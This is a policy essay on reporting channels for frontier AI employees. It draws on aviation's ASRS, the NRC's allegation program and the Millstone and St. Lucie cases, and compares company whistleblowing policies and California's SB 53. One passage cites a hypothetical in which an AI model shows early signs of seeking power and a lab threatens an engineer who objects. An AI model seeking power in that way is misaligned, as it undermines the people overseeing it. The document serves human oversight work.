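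Removing names also protects a pilot better than it would protect an AI researcher, because thousands of crews fly similar routes in similar aircraft, while only a few people may know about a test result. Once NASA has returned the strip that identifies the pilot, it cannot ask her another question or tell her personally what happened. That is acceptable for a lesson about cargo spraying, but an office pursuing an AI employee's concern needs to go back to the employee when the company offers an explanation. It should therefore keep a secure way to contact her until the case is closed.

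Expert analysts would be more important in AI than in aviation because an AI office might get only one report about a dangerous model, and the person who reads it must know which follow-up question to ask. An ASRS analyst who misjudges one report will probably see the problem again in another. NASA's ban on outside jobs with the FAA or airlines is also worth copying, although the AI industry is too young to have many retired professionals to hire.

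### Sharing the lesson with competitors

The failure that led to ASRS could easily happen in AI. One company might discover that a common safety test misses a dangerous capability and correct its own procedure, while its competitors keep relying on the test. NASA warned in an early-2000s paper that companies running closed reporting systems may suppress information that embarrasses them or puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Even when a company handles a report well, other companies learn nothing from it unless someone shares it with them.

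ASRS first alerts the people who can fix a problem, then publishes lessons for everyone else. This approach would work for an AI office with some changes. The office could privately tell other companies that a test is unreliable, without naming the company that found out. It would usually have to delay public lessons, because removing a company's name hides very little if only three companies have built that kind of model. Aviation reports are harder to trace because they are published among many similar ones. The office could combine several cases in one annual account and leave out technical details.

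Wei and Heim point out that sharing a safety hazard is essential to learning from it, whereas sharing a security vulnerability carries its own risks. Publishing a description of a security hole like those Saunders told the Senate about might help a thief if the company had not yet repaired it. The office should therefore alert the company first and publish only after confirming that the hole is closed. ASRS could not do this under its present mandate, because confirming a repair would mean contacting someone other than the reporter.

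## What nuclear power's two reporting routes offer as a template

An AI office would often need to find out whether a report is true. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can do this, unlike the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The NRC licenses the country's nuclear plants, inspects them and can keep them shut. Its allegation program takes safety concerns from plant workers and anyone else. The companies that run the plants also have employee concerns programs, offices outside the line of management that look into safety concerns from staff. A worker whose supervisor ignores her can go to the NRC, the company's program, or both.

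The NRC's guidance to companies on encouraging staff to speak up refers them to a manual from the industry's trade group for the details of a concerns program. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a paper for the NRC's commissioners, briefly describes a program that works as one that ranks concerns by their importance for safety, protects identities, resolves cases promptly and checks that the fixes were adequate.

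### How the regulator handles a concern

The NRC's own procedure, Management Directive 8.8, *Management of Allegations* (2024), is public, and the agency's *Volume 8* list of directives still showed it as active in April 2026. It may change, because a presidential order requires the agency to overhaul its rules and guidance by November 2026, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*.

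Suppose a technician thinks her plant keeps postponing repairs to a backup pump. She can tell any NRC employee in person, by telephone, by email or on paper. She doesn't have to show that the company broke a rule, because the directive defines an allegation as an unproven claim of "impropriety or inadequacy." But she can't ask for an informal opinion like those Frazier's hotline would give. NRC staff accept nothing off the record and file a record of every conversation with her.

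The employee who hears from the technician should send a written account to an allegation coordinator within five days. If the danger is urgent, managers can act at once. Otherwise a review board normally meets within 30 days. It consists of a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other person from the responsible office. A lawyer and an investigator should also attend if she alleges deliberate wrongdoing or retaliation. The board decides how much the pump matters for safety, who will look into it and by when. The technician should also receive a letter within 30 days that restates her concern, so she can correct any misunderstanding.

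The board can send inspectors without the company learning that anyone complained, because inspection reports discuss a problem without mentioning an allegation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* adds that even the inspectors would not know who raised the concern, although the directive lets managers tell them when the work requires it.

Alternatively, the board can ask the company to investigate itself. The NRC's letter describes the problem in enough detail to investigate but leaves out the technician's name. It also sets out what the agency expects of the company's reviewers, including their qualifications and independence. If the company interviews people, it has to explain how it decided how many to interview and what it asked them. NRC staff then check parts of the company's response, for example by confirming that the maintenance records it cites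 exist or by comparing it with recent inspections. If the company's review is poor, they can request another or inspect the pump themselves.

The NRC's promise to protect the technician's identity has many exceptions, which staff must explain to her. The agency may disclose her name because of an urgent danger, a court order, a request from Congress, an investigation of wrongdoing or a freedom-of-information request. If she complains of retaliation, investigators will always name her to the company, because they have to ask why it dismissed her. She can seek a formal confidentiality agreement, but the NRC grants one only when it needs to, and never for a retaliation complaint. If she calls without giving her name, staff should tell her that they can see her number and ask whether they may call it. The NRC is open about these limits, but its process falls well short of the "verifiably anonymous"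 one that AI employees asked for in 2024.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC aims to resolve allegations within 180 days. If a case takes longer, the technician should get a status letter at least every 180 days, and the board should review the case after six months and about every four months after that. When the case closes, the NRC sends her a letter explaining what it did and concluded about each concern. If the company investigated, the letter must also describe the company's answer and how the NRC checked it. If she objects, the board meets again and the NRC normally replies within 30 days. Closure letters give less detail about security concerns, and if she reported a weakness that other plants may share, the letter repeats her concern without giving any findings.

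### How many concerns, and how many hold up

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Each allegation typically contains one to three concerns. From 2020 to 2024, the agency substantiated an average of about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of those about other users of nuclear material, such as fuel plants. In 2024, the shares were 18 percent for reactors and 39 percent for other users, with some cases in the latter group still open.

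An AI office should therefore expect to confirm only a minority of the concerns it receives, and it should tell its funders so in advance. A reasonable concern may still go unconfirmed. The directive describes cases where the worker's facts are correct but don't amount to a safety problem, and others where the NRC never gets enough information to decide.

The figures give a second estimate of an AI office's caseload. The median reactor site produced three allegations from onsite sources in 2024. If a typical site has 800 to 1,000 workers, the same rate among 3,000 AI insiders would produce about ten a year, while the rate at which aviation workers file reports would produce about 280. The nuclear-based estimate could be too low, because nuclear companies' own programs presumably settle many concerns that never reach the regulator, and AI companies' internal channels may settle fewer. Still,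 an office could investigate ten serious cases a year individually, as the NRC does.

### Protecting the worker

Two overlapping rules forbid retaliation. Under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, a worker whose employer punishes her for raising a nuclear safety concern has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate her and pay lost wages. Under the NRC's own regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, the agency can fine the company or act against its licence. A worker may need both routes because the NRC can't get her job back and the Department of Labor can't act against the licence.

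Before the NRC investigates, a worker must give facts suggesting that she raised a concern, that the company then acted against her, and that those responsible knew about the concern and acted at least partly because of it. In 2024, 41 percent of retaliation complaints about reactors met that test. The agency then normally offers mediation. If the two sides settle, it drops its own investigation once its lawyers have checked that the settlement doesn't restrict the worker's right to raise concerns. An AI regulator with that power could have struck out any term in OpenAI's exit agreements that kept people from approaching the regulator.

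The results look weak. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any retaliation complaint from 2024, although most of those that deserved an investigation were still open. Of the few that had passed the initial test and closed, 83 percent ended because the worker withdrew. An employee deciding whether to speak up could reasonably conclude that the law might not help her, or would help only after a long delay.

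The NRC can also intervene before retaliation happens. If a worker has good reason to fear it and agrees to let the NRC name her, the agency can tell senior managers that it knows about her situation and will be watching. An AI office could do this without legal powers, provided the company cared about the office's opinion.

The NRC uses the term "chilled work environment" when groups of employees, rather than one person, believe that the company discourages them from raising safety concerns. If the NRC finds such an environment and thinks the company must act, it typically sends a "chilling effect letter" to make sure the company is correcting the problem. It sent none in 2024, even though it found a chilled work environment that year in a department at the St. Lucie plant in Florida.

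### Millstone

Millstone, a station with three reactors in Waterford, Connecticut, had both reporting routes, and for years neither worked. A partly redacted document on the NRC website describes one employee's worries about spent fuel, the used fuel rods that plants keep under water. He told a manager in writing that the company's responses did not satisfy him and that he might go to the NRC. He suggested an independent review team. Later he wrote that the company's task force was not addressing his concerns, and he took them to the company's concerns program and the NRC.

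In the autumn of 1995, NRC investigators found possible violations in how the oldest reactor, Unit 1, was refuelled and how its spent fuel pool was cooled. Unit 1 was already down for refuelling when the company, a subsidiary of Northeast Utilities, shut Unit 2 in February 1996 because debris could have clogged valves in an emergency cooling system. It shut Unit 3 in March because other safety valves did not meet requirements. In June the NRC put all three reactors in a category they could leave only by a decision of its commissioners.

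The company had long known about its trouble with employees. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) recounts that internal studies going back to 1991 had found that managers resolved problems inadequately and tended to punish people who raised them. A January 1996 study reached similar conclusions, found the concerns program ineffective and blamed a historical lack of support from executives. The company's handling of concerns was still ineffective even after the regulator had confirmed many of the workers' allegations, cited the company for violations and taken enforcement action.

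NRC reviewers then examined ten years of cases. Workers had been sending the agency an average of 42 allegations a year, which the reviewers took as evidence that the company's own program was failing. Workers also believed that managers who retaliated were not disciplined. In a press release, the NRC (1996) blamed the continuing problems mainly on the work environment and management failures.

The order of October 24, 1996, barred the company from restarting any reactor until it had a plan for resolving employees' concerns and protecting the people who raised them. The company also had to hire an independent overseer approved by the NRC. The overseer's staff could not have been directly involved in the activities they would oversee. They would have free access to the site and report at least quarterly to the company and the NRC at the same time, so that managers could not soften a finding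 before the regulator saw it. The company had to answer every recommendation.

If a worker brought the overseer a new concern, it had to encourage her to report it to the company and, if she refused, to the NRC. If she refused that too, the overseer itself forwarded the concern to the NRC, and it could not withhold her name from the agency.

The NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants for the job in April 1997, subject to a final check of its financial independence. According to Callan, the firm identified 12 attributes usually present in a strong safety culture and judged the company against them. The firm reviewed the concerns program, monitored events at the site, and held structured interviews with employees in the summer of 1997 and again in February 1998. The order also required the overseer to examine how promptly and thoroughly the company resolved concerns, how it informed employees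 of the results, and whether its investigations of harassment were adequate.

The company proposed four success criteria for the restart, and Little Harbor assessed them using the 12 attributes. In April 1998 Little Harbor found the company's performance acceptable on all four. NRC staff relied considerably on Little Harbor's findings but also sent their own team. They agreed that the company had met the order's conditions for restarting Unit 3, which had been shut for more than two years. The restart also depended on other matters, including independent checks of the plant's design.

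Oversight continued after the restart, and the staff had wanted at least six more months of evidence. In January 1999, Travers (1999) reported the company's progress to the commissioners in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* and gave the staff's recommendation to close the order. Merrifield (1999) approved closure in *Commissioner Merrifield's Comments on SECY-99-010*, citing evidence of further improvement since the restart and the company's plans for later independent audits.

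Millstone is the best precedent for giving an outside body access to a company's handling of safety concerns, but the evidence that the overseer caused the recovery is thin. The officials who declared success had also designed the remedy. The company replaced key managers during the same period, and Marty Bowling, the outside executive who led Unit 2's recovery, told Nuclear Engineering International that the root cause had been "ineffective leadership". The company also had an exceptional reason to cooperate because three of its reactors were idle. The NRC proposed a $2.1 million fine, which would have been the agency's largest, according to Modern Power Systems' *NRC recommends $2 million fine for Northeast Utilities after safety violations*. The idle reactors almost certainly cost the company far more than that.

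### St. Lucie

The NRC now watches for a sudden rise in allegations from one plant. At St. Lucie, allegations from onsite sources rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. They included ten concerns about a chilling effect and six about retaliation. An NRC assessor led interviews with about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors. The NRC concluded that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns with their superiors.

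An inspection completed in June 2024 shows how easily the NRC could have missed this. Inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection and found that they felt free to raise concerns, but most were hesitant to use the company's concerns program. The company also told the NRC that it had seen no retaliation concerns, in a year when the NRC received six. The NRC did not substantiate any of the six, but the company would not have known that its employees were making such complaints.

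At St. Lucie, the two reporting routes worked only after most operators had stopped trusting their managers. The NRC does not say when the fear began. In December 2024 inspectors reviewed what the company had done to correct the problem, and a further inspection in March 2025 found no new safety culture issues. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) shows allegations from all outside sources falling from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025. The drop could mean that the managers changed or that workers gave up on the regulator, and only further interviews could show which.

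An AI office should interview teams separately for the same reason. If the people who test a model for dangerous capabilities are afraid to speak, a company-wide survey could easily hide it.

### Sending a concern back to the company

The most disputed part of the procedure is asking the accused company to investigate itself. Under an earlier version of the directive, staff were to refer "as many allegations as possible" to the company. In 2009 POGO, a watchdog group, urged the NRC to refer as few as possible. The NRC was already revising its process, and its *Management of Allegations* (2010) drew on a panel's review of how the agency had handled allegations about inattentive security guards.

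When the NRC refers a worker's concern to the company, managers might recognize the worker from the details, alter the evidence or find in their own favour. The NRC still prefers, with good reason, to ask the company "whenever possible and appropriate". The company is responsible for safety, can fix a faulty pump immediately, and has the people, equipment and records at hand. Its answer also shows the regulator how well it deals with employees' concerns, which an inspection of the pump would not reveal.

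To limit the risk, the directive says that staff generally should not ask the company in any of these situations:

- The NRC can't describe the problem without exposing the worker, unless she accepts that risk.
- The company could use what it learns to compromise an investigation or inspection.
- The allegation is against senior managers or the people who would receive the request.
- Another government agency supplied the information and objects to sharing it.

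The board should also consider the worker's view and how well the company has answered earlier requests. In urgent cases, none of these restrictions apply, and the NRC normally calls the company immediately, even if the worker objects, because only the company can act in time.

With those limits, the NRC has the stronger argument in nuclear power, mainly because it can check the company's answer. In AI, by contrast, often only a few people know about a worrying test result, so describing it would expose the person who reported it. Senior executives usually decide when to launch a model, so a concern about a rushed launch is a concern about them. An AI office that followed the NRC's restrictions would therefore refer far fewer cases than the NRC does. It would need another way to see the evidence. Without one, POGO's objection would be decisive, because the office could only pass on the company's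 own findings about itself.

The exception for urgent danger does carry over. If an employee reports that a model due for release tomorrow can help users attack a power grid, the office has to tell someone who can stop the release, and that person works for the company. Before employees give any details, the office should warn them that it would have to alert someone at the company in such a case. It should also know in advance which board member or executive to call when the chief executive is the problem.

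### What stands behind the nuclear regulator

The NRC's letters and deadlines work because of powers that AI bodies mostly lack.

| Power | How it helps with a worker's concern | What AI bodies have today |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | The NRC assesses open concerns before a licensing decision and can act against a licence over retaliation | AI safety institutes do not license frontier models |
| Inspectors on site | They can check a claim without revealing that anyone complained | The US and British institutes test models by agreement with the companies and have no right of entry |
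| Written technical standards | An inspector can compare a pump with a requirement | Mostly safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, plus general duties in EU law |
| Power to keep a plant shut | Millstone could not restart until the NRC was satisfied | The US and British institutes have none; the European Commission can ask a company to restrict or recall a model and fine it for refusing |

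The NRC uses these powers regularly. Its baseline inspection program involves thousands of hours for each reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The agency also rates every reactor each year. NucNet reports that the lowest rating requires a shutdown and that no reactor was in the lowest three categories for 2025. The NRC issued 71 of its more serious enforcement actions against companies and individuals that year, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

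The lack of written standards may be the hardest gap to fill. Nuclear rules are so detailed that a worker who sees something dangerous can often point to a requirement the plant is violating, and the ban on retaliation protects activity connected with those requirements. An AI employee worried about a two-day safety test usually has no rule to cite on how long the test should take. The office's experts would have to judge each case on its merits, and the company could dispute every judgement.

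An AI office could adopt some of the procedure without legal powers. It could promise a letter restating the concern, a review board within a fixed time and a closure letter that separates the company's answer from the office's own findings. It would have to work faster than the NRC, because a company can release a model before a board that meets within 30 days has seen the concern. It should also be careful about publishing statistics. The NRC publishes no allegation counts for most small licensees, because a company with few workers might work out who complained. The same risk would apply to a safety team of twenty.

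The NRC's treatment of late concerns is also worth copying. When an allegation bears on a pending licence, staff must decide whether they can approve the licence before resolving it. If possible, they send their assessment at least 30 working days before the company is ready. A frontier AI company could similarly agree by contract not to release a model until someone outside the launch team has considered every serious open concern in writing.

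A contract could also give the office the kind of access that Little Harbor had at Millstone. But Northeast Utilities granted that access because its reactors could not run until it did. An AI company that signed voluntarily could withdraw during the first serious dispute, unless withdrawing meant losing something it valued, such as insurance, a large customer or permission to sell to governments.

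## Option one: an office inside the company

A frontier AI company could host the office. The staff could read a test log without negotiating for access, and hazardous details would stay inside the company. But the staff would depend on the company for their pay. Nuclear companies' employee concerns programs are offices of this kind, and the one at Millstone was ineffective for years while executives gave it little support.

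### Three possible forms

In the simplest form, the board of directors appoints an ombudsperson who reports to the board, not to the chief executive. She would hear concerns in confidence, ask managers for an explanation, and tell the directors if the explanation was poor. She would also need someone who could check technical claims.

Two early proposals, both from 2023, would give the job to a body with other duties. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes internal audit, a team that checks whether a company's risk management works. In the model most listed companies use, product teams form the first line and are responsible for the risks. A second line, which usually includes compliance staff, advises and challenges them. Internal audit is the third line and reports directly to the board. Directors need it because many work part-time and rely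 on executives, who may tell them only what they want to hear.

Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire him if he speaks up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who could take the case to the board and advise him on protecting himself. Because the auditors work for the same company, he could show them details that would be dangerous to disclose outside it.

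Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors don't typically act as a contact for whistleblowers, but their ordinary work would prepare them for it. He wants them to attend meetings, interview staff and review documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework, the published rules for handling dangerous models. A team that does this every month could also check an employee's account.

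Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, so he wants outside auditors as well. Few people know both AI and auditing. Auditors may also annoy the people they check, and a flaw they find in a risk assessment could delay a release by weeks or months, though Schuett thinks such a delay might be in the company's interest.

The other proposal would use an ethics board, a group that promotes ethical behaviour at a company and may be part of the company or contracted by it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) say in *How to design an AI ethics board* that the board could take an employee's concern to the directors. It could also advise the employee on finding a lawyer, or even on leaking information to the press or a government agency. Few companies would knowingly pay for advice on leaking. Employees would have to trust the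 board and know that it protects whistleblowers, and at least one member would need relevant experience. Schuett and colleagues call the role "very promising" but warn that it "could easily make things worse".

Some of these boards have not lasted long. Google shut its AI advisory council a week after announcing it, after protests over some of its members. Nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, the Taser maker, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Their resignations made the disagreement public, but if the board had been handling an employee's case, she would have lost her contact.

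Internal audit looks like the best of these bodies for investigating a concern, because auditors work full-time and are used to demanding documents. They may be worse at talking to a frightened employee. An ombudsperson could take the first call and pass technical claims to the auditors, as long as both report to the directors.

### What the companies have now

OpenAI first published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a much longer version, OpenAI (2026), in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 that covers only suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) summarizes it. Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct.

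| Type of report | Who receives it | Can it bypass managers and lawyers? | Anonymity | What the reporter is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: misconduct | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or the Integrity Line hotline, among others | Partly. Compliance runs the hotline and the company may notify the board's Audit Committee | Anonymous reports, spoken or written | Acknowledgement within two business days, an update normally within 30 days, then the outcome as far as privacy allows |
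| OpenAI: safety concern | Compliance, directly or through the hotline | Partly. Compliance may take it to the board's safety committee, but the policy gives the reporter no direct route there | The same hotline | When the review has ended, with no deadline |
| Anthropic: breach of the RSP | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | It bypasses the reporter's own managers, but both recipients are senior executives | A reporting tool from an outside supplier, NAVEX | No deadline in AIWI's summary |
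| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI has separate procedures for reports of misconduct and safety concerns. For misconduct, investigators gather documents and interview people. For safety concerns, OpenAI says its review is not a formal investigation. Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision in question with enough information. They may then take the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee.

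This review could catch a test result that never reached the people in charge. It would be much less useful in a case like Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, where a company knows its model can help users attack critical infrastructure and releases it anyway. Compliance could find that the right executives had seen the results and close the review, leaving the model as dangerous as before.

OpenAI also sorts some reports by intent, which an employee may not be able to judge. It lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, among safety concerns, but treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A tester who finds that someone skipped a required test may not know whether they did so deliberately. OpenAI could solve this by formally investigating any apparent breach and deciding at the end whether it was intentional.

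OpenAI states that it cannot access data that would identify someone who uses the hotline anonymously. Employees have to take its word for this, so the process isn't "verifiably anonymous" in the sense that the 2024 letter suggests. OpenAI's earlier *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report, but the 2026 version contains no such ban. OpenAI may have kept the rule in another document, but it belongs in this one, because a manager can often recognize the writer from what a report describes.

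OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who go to a government authority, and they do not have to tell the company first. The signers of the 2024 letter wanted an independent organization as a third recipient of reports, but OpenAI does not offer one. Contractors can use the policy, but it mentions former employees only in its EU appendix. In the post announcing the revision, OpenAI (2026) repeated that current and former employees may reveal trade secrets only in legally protected disclosures.

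AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version with outside experts and sent OpenAI its criticisms. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the criticisms arrived.

The new policy improved on the old one by giving Compliance a larger role. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that reports under the old policy went through the legal team, which would also defend the company if the employee sued. AIWI still found it unclear how independent Compliance is of lawyers, HR and executives. In Schuett's terms, compliance normally belongs to the second line of defense, so moving reports there doesn't give them the independence of internal audit. The policy also has no appeal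 process. OpenAI doesn't rule out claiming legal privilege over its discussions of a report, which could prevent the employee from obtaining them in a retaliation case.

Anthropic's procedure has a more specific conflict. Its Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports that the company has broken the RSP, but his duties under the version then in force included approving training and deployment decisions, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). So an employee who thinks a release broke the rules would normally report it to someone who may have approved it. She can go to the president instead if she sees the conflict, but the president is also an executive. A named director would be a better alternative.

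Anthropic's channel seems open to research partners and outside evaluators, whom many schemes leave out. AIWI also credits Anthropic as the first frontier company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own reporting system.

The narrow scope is harder to defend. Anthropic issued a third version of the RSP in February 2026, and each revision can change which decisions count as breaches. For other worries, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but it describes only the channel for RSP breaches as anonymous. An employee who thinks the RSP itself is too weak could raise that in the forum, perhaps under her own name.

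Outsiders know very little about the remaining companies. In July 2025 xAI said it kept its whistleblowing policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees", according to *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of answers collected by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. This explains little, because nearly every company's policy applies mainly to its own staff. In the institute's next round, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI again reported a private policy, as did Anthropic, which published its policy a month later. Meta and Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs.

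### Pressure to publish, and a score for what companies wrote

AIWI began its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies, lawyers and academics. The campaign asks for two levels of openness. At the first, a company publishes its policy. At the second, it publishes figures on how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often people who made reports suffer retaliation and whether they were satisfied.

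By December 2025, two of the six companies that AIWI follows had reached the first level, and AIWI knew of no AI company that had reached the second. During a review of its RSP, Anthropic had informally given METR some figures on use. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

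The second level would be more useful to an employee than the first. Even at OpenAI, which now has the most complete policy in the industry, employees can't look up how many people have used the hotline for a safety concern or how often such a concern reached the board. If detailed figures might expose someone, a company could publish a combined total for several years, or let an outside reviewer see the cases and report on them in general terms.

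Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organization SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention and can get up to 100 percent on the others. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores.

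The median company scored only 18 percent overall, and the best, Anthropic, scored 34. Speaking up was scored as part of risk culture, together with the example leaders set and staff awareness of risk, so the scores don't show how well any one company did on speaking up alone. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less on risk culture. NVIDIA did best with 75 percent, followed by Anthropic and xAI with 50. Schuett's proposal for internal audit has evidently not made much headway. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50 percent.

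Stelling and colleagues based their scores only on the companies' safety frameworks, so OpenAI got no credit for its Raising Concerns Policy. They acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. The scores are therefore better evidence of what a company has promised in its framework than of what would happen to an employee who complained.

### What California now requires

California has made part of an internal office compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. AIWI describes these duties for the companies it covers:

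- They must give employees an anonymous internal channel.
- While they investigate a report, they must update the person who made it every month.
- Every quarter they must report on whistleblowing activity to their officers and directors.
- They need a separate route for cases that involve senior leaders.
- They must notify employees of their rights every year and keep the notice on display.

The monthly update may help employees who report concerns the most, because it stops a company from accepting a concern and then falling silent. The quarterly report brings concerns to the directors even if no executive wants to raise them. But a company could test and release a model within a quarter, so the office would need a faster way to raise concerns about a pending launch.

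AIWI's list doesn't require anyone independent to judge whether the employee is right. In an ordinary case, the officers who read the report could include the executives who made the disputed decision. The law also defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047, the bill the governor vetoed a year earlier, and sets a higher threshold for the information it protects, according to Transformer. AIWI explains that the law protects only employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks, so an engineer on a product team who came across a dangerous result might not qualify.

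AIWI thinks OpenAI meets the core requirements, and it praises the company for apparently opening the anonymous channel to all staff. However, OpenAI's policy does not explicitly promise the monthly updates, the quarterly reports, the annual notice or the separate route for cases about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these in practice, but an employee who read only the policy would not know whether to expect them.

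### A dismissal that an internal office could hardly settle

In January 2026, the month it published its revised policy, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had spoken out against "adult mode", a plan, announced by Sam Altman the previous October, to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She denies this, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. TechSpot writes that her dismissal was reportedly unrelated to any issue she had raised. Both articles draw on the Wall Street Journal.

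The public facts fit either account. OpenAI may have dismissed the employee for discrimination, or it may have used a colleague's complaint as a pretext for removing a critic of one of its products. To tell which happened, an investigator would have to read the complaint, find out who made the decision and what they had said about her objections, and see how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against other people.

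An internal office could get those records faster than anyone else. But if it found that OpenAI had acted properly, Beiermeister and many of her former colleagues would have reason to doubt the finding, since the investigators would work for OpenAI. If it found against OpenAI, it would contradict its own employer about the dismissal of a vice president. The office should therefore hand retaliation complaints, especially those about an executive's decision, to an outside investigator whom both sides accept.

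Her case is an imperfect test of a safety channel, because sexual content in a chatbot is very different from stolen model files or help with a cyberattack. Staff with more serious worries could still learn from it. They can't see the evidence either, and must decide whether to speak up anyway.

### Access and dependence

The case for an internal office is strongest when time is short. If a tester finds a dangerous capability the day before a release, colleagues with access to the model can repeat her test that evening. She doesn't have to remove confidential facts from her question, as she would with Third Opinion, or wait weeks for experts to reply. Joshua Achiam's objection to the 2024 letter, that confidential information can be dangerous in itself, mostly doesn't apply when the information stays inside the company.

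An internal office can do little for anyone outside its company. If it learned that a safety test was faulty, it would have no authority to warn competitors that rely on the same test. It would also see too few cases to notice a pattern across the industry.

Dependence on the employer is the greater weakness. AIWI cites Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that people who first reported inside their companies accounted for 95 percent of the retaliation cases the agency documented. That figure overstates the danger of internal reporting, because most people who go to the agency raise the matter internally first, and an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Still, nearly everyone at risk of retaliation would probably go through an internal office, if there were one, before going anywhere else.

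Some employees would also have less legal protection than they assume. AIWI points out that, under a Supreme Court ruling, the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, doesn't protect people from retaliation unless they report to the Securities and Exchange Commission as well as inside their company. AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally. An honest internal office would give employees the same advice before they said anything that identified them.

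Safeguards on the office's appointments and budget could make it less dependent on executives, but the company would still be the employer. How much that matters depends on the concern. AIWI suggests that employees ask how likely senior managers are to be unaware of the problem, and whether fixing it would suit them. If an engineer discovers that hundreds of colleagues can copy the company's most valuable model, her managers may not know and have good reason to restrict access, so an internal office is probably the quickest way to get the problem fixed. The office would be much less useful to a tester who has seen executives read an alarming result and keep the launch date, unless it could take her concern to directors willing to overrule them.

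## Option two: an independent office for the whole industry

A single office, independent of the companies, could serve employees across the frontier AI industry. Its staff would not depend for their pay on the executives whose decisions employees dispute. But they would have to negotiate for access to test logs, which an internal office could get quickly.

### What a shared office would add

An employee who thinks her company rushes its safety tests often knows only how her own company works. An office that had heard from staff at four companies could tell her whether a two-day test is normal, and tell her directors if their company tests less than its competitors. Companies have already answered an outsider's questions on similar subjects. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI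 completed a detailed questionnaire from the testing group METR. The companies let METR publish the report without needing their approval. METR found, among other things, that the companies varied in how thoroughly they tracked their internal use of computing power.

A shared office would also make employees who report concerns harder to identify. If it warned several companies about a common practice, managers couldn't easily tell which company the report had come from, let alone which employee. This protection would mostly disappear if the concern was about one unreleased model and only a few people knew the facts.

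The aviation and nuclear comparisons suggested the industry might produce from 10 to 280 concerns a year. If five companies each ran their own office and received equal shares, each office would handle between 2 and 56. Two cases a year would hardly keep investigators in practice. The staff of a shared office would see every case and could notice when two companies had made the same mistake.

A shared office's staff would hold the secrets of direct competitors, so a leak could damage several companies at once. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators wait for a set period before joining a competitor of a company they have assessed. A shared office would need a similar rule.

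### Three ways to found it

Nobody appears to have founded such an office yet. Its power over a company would depend largely on what the company had signed.

| Founding model | What the office can demand | What it can do if a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among companies | Whatever the contract lists, such as test records, interviews and a written answer by a deadline | Go to arbitration or court, if the contract allows it |
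| Charity that companies recognize | Whatever each company has promised, which may vary | Publicize the broken promise, or enforce it if it is legally binding |
| Charity that companies do not recognize | Nothing | Help the employee reach a regulator, or publish what it may lawfully disclose |

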